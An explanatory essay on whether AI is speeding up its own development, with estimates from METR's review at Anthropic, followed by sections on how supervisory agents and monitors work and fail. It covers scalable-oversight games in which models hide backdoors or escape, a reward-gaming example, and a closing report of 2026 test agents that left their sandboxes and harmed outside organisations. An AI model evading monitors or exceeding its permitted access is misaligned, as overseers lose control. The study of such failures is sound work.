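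To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier release did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

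Engineers reported the fourfold gain to their employer, and the authors think it is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the result would be only about 4% a point. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on research as a whole is probably even smaller.

Other uncertainties point in the opposite direction. The estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency every year comes from a 2024 study of the initial stage of training. A 2026 estimate for all of model development is a tenfold improvement a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, research effort may also be growing faster than the authors assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that AI coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

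The loop could also have strengthened recently, even if it was too weak on average. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points each raised productivity by 2% and the last eight by 16%. Productivity would again rise nearly fourfold in total, but the loop would already have passed the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, and they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If their inputs are roughly right, their result is good evidence that the loop has been too weak on average since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

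Chan and colleagues also say that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' work for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. They conclude only that there is a coherent route to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence so far.

Software feedback alone may also be too narrow a test of whether AI progress will run away. When AI becomes more capable, AI companies earn more and can buy more chips, which makes their next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback could accelerate progress even if software feedback alone would not, though the acceleration would be slower.

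Forecasters disagree about how likely this is. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with the survey's, because AI could take over the research without speeding it up.

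Even then, progress could be very fast for a time. Suppose full automation immediately makes software progress ten times as fast, which is within Davidson and Houlden's range, but r is only 0.8. Progress slows from the first day, but by the time it returns to its old pace, less than two years later, software is 10,000 times as efficient. An r below 1 would rule out runaway growth in the model's sense, but people could still lose control during that time.

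## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Most estimates of the feedback loop rely on public data, but the work that could set off an intelligence explosion happens inside a few companies that publish little about it. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let an outside group look at its internal records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The group was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. AI companies give it access to their models, but it takes no payment from them for its work. Its staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

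METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is a little more cautious and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

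On an index of this kind, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line. If the line becomes twice as steep, the underlying capability doubles in half the time, for example every four months instead of every eight.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, since Anthropic's use of computing power was already growing before October 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

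That is 80% of the acceleration, which is much less than 80% of the progress. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without AI.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's finding as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic has therefore not reached recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

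METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no clear one. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### How well the evidence supports the estimate

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more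 than would be ideal.

The redactions weaken the 80% estimate more than the 1.9 figure. Readers can see which index METR used and judge whether it is a good one, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are largely missing from the public version. The case for a feedback loop depends on that attribution. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which is a modest reason to trust METR.

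METR's estimate of 1.9 also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes new unreleased models. With public models alone, as thezvi concedes, someone could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

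*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The figure may fall because Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts a year behind its rivals and draws level in a year has made two years of progress in one, although the best models in the industry have advanced by only one year.

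Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has sped up, but says that much of the gain came from catching up to the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding may be compatible with METR's, since METR ruled out only a speed-up in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

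METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. It also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has at times understated how quickly the models' practical effects were growing.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already decided what it would count as a dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the definition in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing the risks of more capable models. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions:

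1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Crossing the threshold brings further security and monitoring duties, so Anthropic has an interest in how people read these conditions.

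In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident that the speedup was below that level, partly because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement. METR reviewed the public report and a private version, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

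In early November, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take part in the assessment and has read only the public version, but concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The published numbers are consistent with either reading. METR's baseline is the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 20% above METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold increase over the baseline would be only a 1.6-fold increase over that earlier pace. The policy is also unclear on whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it. On the other hand, the words "expects" and "plausibly" are easy to satisfy, and a company that sees its research speeding up could meet the first condition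 with a forecast.

When METR's assessment came out, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to the policy. That analysis could settle the question of the baseline if it includes the numbers.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI development, it must be speeding up researchers much more than twofold. She arrives at roughly tenfold in three steps, each with its own assumption.

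The first step separates software from hardware. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in software that let a company get more from the same chips. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software must have supplied all of the acceleration. If *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from software and *P* is the new overall pace compared with the old one, software must now be improving at this multiple of its old rate:

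1 + (P − 1)/s

When *P* is 2, the multiple is 3 if software used to supply half of the progress and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up may be smaller than METR thinks and AI may not have caused all of it.

In the second step, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in discovering compute multipliers. She uses the standard Cobb-Douglas formula from economics, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the increase in discovery, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour.

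The third step adds diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that several months of this have brought the multiple to about ten, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

The table shows how much the first two steps depend on the starting estimate. It assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and leaves out diminishing returns.

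| Overall pace compared with before | Labour needed if software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | Labour needed if software supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 5.5 times | 7.8 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 3 | 16 times | 25 times |

The required increase in labour is only about threefold at 1.4, the figure that includes other laboratories' models. It also depends on the relative weights given to labour and experiments. If labour counts for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, a two- to threefold increase in discovery needs only about three to five times as much labour. If the weights are reversed, it needs between eight and 27 times as much. Half the extra labour would be enough if Anthropic also ran twice as many experiments as its old trend implied.

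A tenfold increase in Cotra's sense means that each researcher gets ten days of work done every day, as if AI let them think, read, speak and type ten times faster. She points out that this is much more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because the team's members would partly hinder one another.

She finds some support in what Anthropic's staff say. Those who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, which people answered with little effort. Even if individuals work faster, the whole company may not, for instance when a programmer writes code faster than colleagues can review it.

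METR had made similar complaints earlier in the year. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. It defined such a gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in return for staff who could do four hours' work in every hour, meetings included.

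If a tenfold increase in labour is hard to believe, that is also a reason to doubt one of the assumptions Cotra used to derive it, such as the assumption that AI caused most of a true doubling. The polls are too weak to show whether the tenfold increase is real or one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Research without an answer key

The AECI mostly measures performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so we expect the index to rise faster than models improve at skills that are hard to grade. AI research needs both kinds of skill. Besides writing code that a program can test, researchers have to choose questions worth asking, and only experienced people can judge how well they did that.

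In a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested some of these skills in publicly available models. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But some capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can score.

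Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had found a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and Anthropic's internal models are newer than the one it tested. Still, good engineering with poor research judgment is what we would expect from METR's account of AI as an assistant.

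Naam has a broader objection, based on how AI performs in everyday use at two other companies. Forecasters often rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at 80% success in early 2026. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates of the horizon based on capability index scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

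Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist who knows the code might do the same task up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart showed, real work would be only about eight months behind the benchmark.

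Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He therefore expects the gap to widen. But researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even while the models got better.

His data don't directly contradict METR's finding, since they come from other companies. An assistant that is reliable only on short tasks can also speed up a large company if people use it thousands of times a day. His figures are harder to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour. That would require people to do the same work in a tenth of the time, including the time they spend checking the assistant's output and fitting the pieces together.

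### Earlier automation and a self-sustaining explosion

Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will take over AI research sooner than people expected, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second prediction depends on the whole feedback loop, which he divides into three stages:

1. More capable models do more of the research labour.
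2. More labour increases the total research effort, even with the same computing power.
3. More effort produces more capable models.

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because AI seems to have added a great deal of labour while its capabilities rose by only about as much as they used to in two years.

He has changed his mind only slightly about the second. Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But if a shortage of chips limited progress to five times its old pace, a company progressing at twice the old pace might barely notice, so METR's findings are weak evidence about whether such a limit exists. They also don't show how much progress depends on algorithms that work only in large models.

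His update on the third stage depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI supplied less extra labour than METR thinks, a given amount of research effort must yield more progress than it seemed to, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Catching up could also explain the acceleration, because a company that is behind can get more from its effort by adopting methods that others have already found.

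Davidson concludes that things "could still go either way", but he expects full automation to make progress much faster even without a self-sustaining explosion. Cotra is more alarmed, arguing that the gains could compound very quickly and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each improvement in the models will keep speeding up researchers enough to outweigh diminishing returns, which means assuming that the loop already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier estimated that, on average, it did not.

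### What a doubled pace shows about a singularity

Growth that shifts once from a steady pace to a faster steady pace is still exponential. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would have to keep rising. Suppose Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in the first year after the change. If it keeps that pace, it will make six years' worth in three years. If the pace doubles every year, it will make 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. If the early gains run out and the pace falls to 1.5 and then 1.2, the total will be 4.7. All three paths are identical in the first year, and METR had only about a year of data after the change.

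METR's findings are still evidence for one part of Good's argument. If METR's attribution is right, machines already contribute substantially to designing better machines. Further measurements could show whether this feedback is getting stronger. The most useful would track the same index for several companies, along with their spending on staff and experiments, so that the effects of catching up or of extra inputs are not mistaken for AI's contribution.

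A doubled pace doesn't show that growth has escaped human control. People at Anthropic still direct the research, and METR reports no evidence that an order to stop would fail. But the faster pace leaves Anthropic less time to decide whether to give one. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A three-month safety review of Model 2 would still have been under way when Model 4 was ready.

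Anthropic's researchers asked for the agents' help and used it, so as far as the public evidence shows, the agents did not have to break any rules to speed up AI development.

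## How supervisory agents work and when they can succeed

Supervisory agents are meant to handle cases where an agent attempts something its owners would forbid if they were watching. They can do this well, but only under conditions that become harder to meet as agents improve.

### One action under supervision

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a folder of old backups and decides to delete it. Under supervision, the deletion goes through five steps:

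1. The agent proposes the action by writing the command it wants to run. Nothing runs yet.
2. The supervisory agent checks the command against the task and the company's rules, one of which might forbid deleting backups less than a year old.
3. It reaches a verdict, which is to allow the command, refuse it or treat it as doubtful.
4. An allowed command runs. A refused command doesn't, and the agent has to find another way to free up space. A doubtful one waits while a person decides.
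5. A log records the proposal, the verdict and the reason, so that people can later work out what happened.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode of its coding tool in which a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones, such as deleting many files at once. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), safe actions go ahead, and when the check blocks a risky one, Claude looks for another route. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

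In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews commands and file changes that users previously had to approve themselves. Asking users to approve every action led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention. Hightower (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, though that alone is weak evidence of inattention because most commands are harmless. Anthropic also ran a study in which it planted dangerous commands among those shown to 1,053 paid testers. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was studying its own product, and testers may be less careful than people working on files they care about, but the gap is large enough that the classifier is probably better at reviewing routine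 commands.

### Gartner's three roles and its forecast

Gartner (2025) divides guardian agents, its name for supervisory agents, into three roles. Reviewers check an AI system's output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is working. In the backup example, a reviewer might check the agent's report on how much space it had freed, and a monitor would flag the deletion, but only a protector could stop it.

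The roles overlap in practice. In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, the Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer describes a guardian agent that checks machine translations before anyone reads them, and calls it a protector, although it also acts as a reviewer. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* presents similar functions as successive phases of development: quality control, observation, and protection, which includes shutting down "rogue AI". Gartner therefore expects protection, the function that matters most for preventing a loss of control, to mature last.

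Gartner predicted in 2025 that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports that companies spend less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents, and that as of March 2026 Gartner expected this share to reach 5 to 7% by 2028.

These are best treated as estimates from the sellers' side of the market. Gartner sells advice about such purchases, and software vendors use its reports as advertising. One vendor, AgilePoint, offers the *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (Litan and Plummer, 2026) for free on a page that includes a projected market size of more than $3 billion by 2030. In the poll that Gartner published alongside its 2025 forecast, 147 respondents answered a question about how many AI agents they had deployed, which is weak evidence of future spending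 on supervision. Even a correct forecast of spending wouldn't show how many harmful actions the products stop.

Plummer, a Gartner analyst, writes that guardian agents "aren't a silver bullet" and belong in a layered approach. According to Gartner's market guide, they could introduce errors and vulnerabilities of their own, so companies need to monitor them too and keep timestamped logs that nobody can alter. This chain of supervisors has to end with either people or something simple enough to trust without a supervisor.

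### Treating agents like employees

The journalist Timothy Lee makes the best case for supervision in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. Organisations have always delegated work to people who might pursue their own goals, and they have developed ways to limit the damage. Lee argues that many of these methods will also work on AI agents, and that some will work better than they do on people.

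The principle of least privilege is to give workers access only to what their job requires. It is hard to apply strictly to people because they do many tasks in a week. But a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains only the files the task needs. If the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and tries again. In the backup example, the agent couldn't have deleted backups that weren't in its sandbox, so nobody would have had to watch each command. Lee came to prefer this approach after using Claude Code, where he often didn't understand what he was approving and began giving blanket permission.

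Another method is to separate proposing, reviewing and executing. Software companies record every change so that they can undo it. They also run automatic tests, ask an experienced developer to review the code, and perhaps release the change to 1% of users first. Similar stages come before a new factory, an important court motion or a clinical study.

Lee uses this to answer a 2024 warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition might force organisations to cut back on human checks. He points out that banks and hospitals could already move faster with less oversight, but choose not to because the harm from a serious mistake would outweigh the time saved. Review also takes little time compared with execution. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but construction would still take months or years, so a week of review would hardly delay the opening. Human review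 would be useful even if the designer were superhuman, because a chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she forgot to mention an important goal.

This is convincing for factories and hospitals but less so for AI research, where many experiments run in software and can finish long before a week-long review would. A reader's comment below the article adds that a sandbox only holds an agent that can't hack its way out, and that human approval only helps if the agent can't talk people into approving its plans. Lee says he doesn't really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence. His argument is therefore good evidence that companies can supervise agents somewhat like today's, but it can't show that supervision would control an intelligence explosion, because he assumes there won't be one.

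### Handing supervision to machines

Investor Jaan Tallinn and AI researcher Richard Ngo consider much more capable systems in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter they wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model. They propose building AI "delegates" that carry out tasks on request but have no lasting goals beyond those tasks. To keep delegates within these bounds, users would continually evaluate what they do and mark them down even for helpful actions nobody had asked for.

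Tallinn and Ngo expect that human evaluation will eventually become inadequate. Experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell whether a program's surprising move is a mistake or brilliant, and decisions in the wider world are harder to judge. An AI system can also learn to look good to the person evaluating it. In one experiment, a person rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

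Tallinn and Ngo discuss two ways for AI to help people supervise AI systems. People can use it as a tool, such as a reward model, which learns to imitate human judgments and then applies them to billions of steps that nobody could check by hand. Or they can delegate the supervision itself to another AI system, which Tallinn and Ngo call recursive supervision. In a version called debate, two systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which is more persuasive.

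Reward modelling and debate both still need people. When the people in one set of experiments stopped supplying new judgments, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model still scored highly. Debate works only if the debaters can find the flaws in a deceptive argument and the human judge can tell which accusations are true. Tallinn and Ngo call recursive supervision speculative and also suggest slowing capabilities research to give safety research more time.

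### Five conditions for success

These proposals and their weaknesses suggest five conditions that a supervisory agent has to meet to stop a harmful action:

1. **It sees the action.** If an agent hands part of its work to another agent that nobody is watching, the supervisor may never see the harmful part.
2. **It can judge the action.** A command to delete a folder is easy to understand, but a small change to a training program might have effects that take weeks to appear.
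3. **It doesn't share the agent's errors.** If both are copies of one model, and that model mistakes the only backup for a duplicate, the supervisor will approve the deletion.
4. **It acts in time.** In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that share prices collapsed within minutes.
5. **It has the authority to stop the action.** A monitor in Gartner's sense can only report it.

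Conditions 2 and 3 are hard to meet together. The model best able to judge an advanced agent's work may be another copy of the same model, but that copy is also the most likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. A model from a different developer might make different mistakes but understand less of the work.

A harmful action gets through if any one condition fails. If each condition holds for 99% of harmful actions, and the failures are unrelated, the supervisor stops about 95% of them.

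### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of them misses about 180 a year. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless actions, it sends people about 1,000 harmless actions a day to review, along with nine or ten harmful ones.

At five minutes a case, reviewing the flagged actions would keep more than ten people busy full time, and only about one case in a hundred would be harmful. If these reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would stop only about 13% of all harmful actions, even though the monitor had flagged 95% of them. They would probably do better, because they would know that each case had triggered an alarm. But people who see a hundred false alarms for every real one are likely to develop approval fatigue too.

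The company could add a second, equally good monitor. How much this helps depends on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes and what happens when they disagree.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed per year | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | about 180 | about 1,000 |
| Two with independent errors, either can raise an alarm | about 9 | about 2,000 |
| Two with independent errors, both must agree | about 360 | about 1 |
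| Two with identical errors | about 180 | about 1,000 |

If two monitors each catch 95% of harmful actions, the second catches 95% of what the first misses when their errors are independent, and none of it when their errors are identical. Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. The company can't tell where from their separate scores, but it can measure this by planting harmful actions and counting how many of the first monitor's misses the second one catches.

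The false-alarm rate in this example is lower than the one Anthropic measured. BestHub reports that auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests, a rate that would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day in this example. Because auto mode sends Claude to look for another route, many of these false alarms might use computing time but never reach a person. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than it should. The 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different.

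Whether 180 misses a year is acceptable depends on how much damage the worst ones do. Most might involve deleted files that someone can restore. If one miss in 10,000 did permanent damage, the company could expect such a miss about once every 55 years. But if its agents' activity doubled every four months, they would take 64 times as many actions after two years, and the company could expect permanent damage about once a year unless the monitor improved.

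### When the agent outgrows its supervisor

The 95% would probably not stay fixed either. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get away with something and a "Guard" tries to prevent it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

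1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H is the Houdini's rating in that game and G is the Guard's. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind, and about 1% when it is 800 points behind.

How much general ability helps a model depends on the game and the role it plays. In debates about factual questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hiding a backdoor (a secret malfunction) in a program, greater ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. From these patterns, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability. The results were 9.4% in a role-play about an AI system escaping from a company, 10% for backdoors, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 51.7% for debate. Even the debate result is hardly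 better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The success rates fall further as the gap grows.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, a strategy that should help the Guard. A trusted model checks one slightly more capable than itself, which then checks the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only 59% of the time. Smaller steps make each check easier, and Engels and colleagues found that they help if the Guard has the advantage when both models are equally capable. If the Houdini has the advantage, a single step appears to be best.

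Repeated risks accumulate. If each month brings a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls to about half after 69 months.

The percentages are not forecasts for real companies. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, and they measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes on chatbots' answers. In the backdoor game, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their programs worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot. The results also apply to agents that work against their supervisor, while most of what a company's monitor catches may be accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't trying to hide it, so a much less capable supervisor may still notice.

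### Groups of agents

A supervisor could also judge every agent correctly and still miss what they do together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the report, though none of them could do the whole job alone. If the group gradually took on more kinds of work, it might become AGI at no clear moment, and a monitor that checked one action at a time could approve every step.

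Five researchers at Google DeepMind propose running AI agents in a controlled market with four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Monitors would map which agents work together and look for sudden jumps in what a group can do. Several independent bodies would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Stopping one agent wouldn't be enough if it had already passed its work to others, so the system would also have to track and stop those tasks.

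Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people can do most of the supervision themselves. Agents may have to act faster than people can review to keep the market competitive, and a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. They therefore suggest "circuit breakers" that automatically slow or halt activity, for instance when transactions between agents suddenly increase. The exact thresholds should stay secret, because agents would probably learn to stay just below any limit they knew.

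The proposal is untested. According to the paper, the layers would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated, which may be hard to achieve when many agents and monitors are copies of a few models. The paper also acknowledges that central controls create a new danger, because whoever captured them could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

Some of the proposed measures would apply even if no agent had broken a rule. If a group's test scores rose suddenly, or its agents created new agents too quickly, the system could cap the group's resources. In an emergency, it could disable every tool that lets agents modify themselves. These measures are closer to limits on pace than to safeguards on actions.

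### Checking a procedure once

In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli (2025) avoids most of the monitoring problem by keeping AI agents out of direct control. He proposes that advanced AI write deterministic procedures, which always give the same output for the same input, and that people check these and decide whether to use them. To manage a city's water supply, for example, an AI system would write a control program in small modules and explain each one. Engineers would test the modules and, where possible, prove mathematically that the most critical ones are correct. If the city's elected officials approved the program, it would run the pumps on an ordinary computer, with no language model involved.

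Having people examine one program before it runs makes it much easier to meet the conditions of seeing the action and acting in time. They could take as long as they liked, whereas a monitor would have to judge a million separate actions every day.

They would still need to be able to judge the program. A deterministic program reliably repeats any mistake it contains, and a capable system could hide a backdoor in the program's code, a situation that Engels and colleagues simulated in a simple form. Rivelli accepts that complete mathematical proof may not be practical for very complex programs in the near term. Nobody can predict how some deterministic programs will behave without running them, so he would also continue to monitor them in use. He says that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced AI system that intends to deceive people.

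Rivelli's approach suits water supplies and air traffic control better than AI research. The main product of AI research is usually another neural network, which engineers can't yet read and verify line by line as they might a control program. A government could adopt his proposal for all its critical infrastructure while AI companies kept using their models to build more capable ones.

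## What happened when agents escaped supervision in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI took harmful actions against outside companies. Agents at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, did the same to outside people and organisations. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Both organisations published detailed accounts that show where supervision failed.

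### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the models with fewer safeguards than its customers get, to measure the most they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection.

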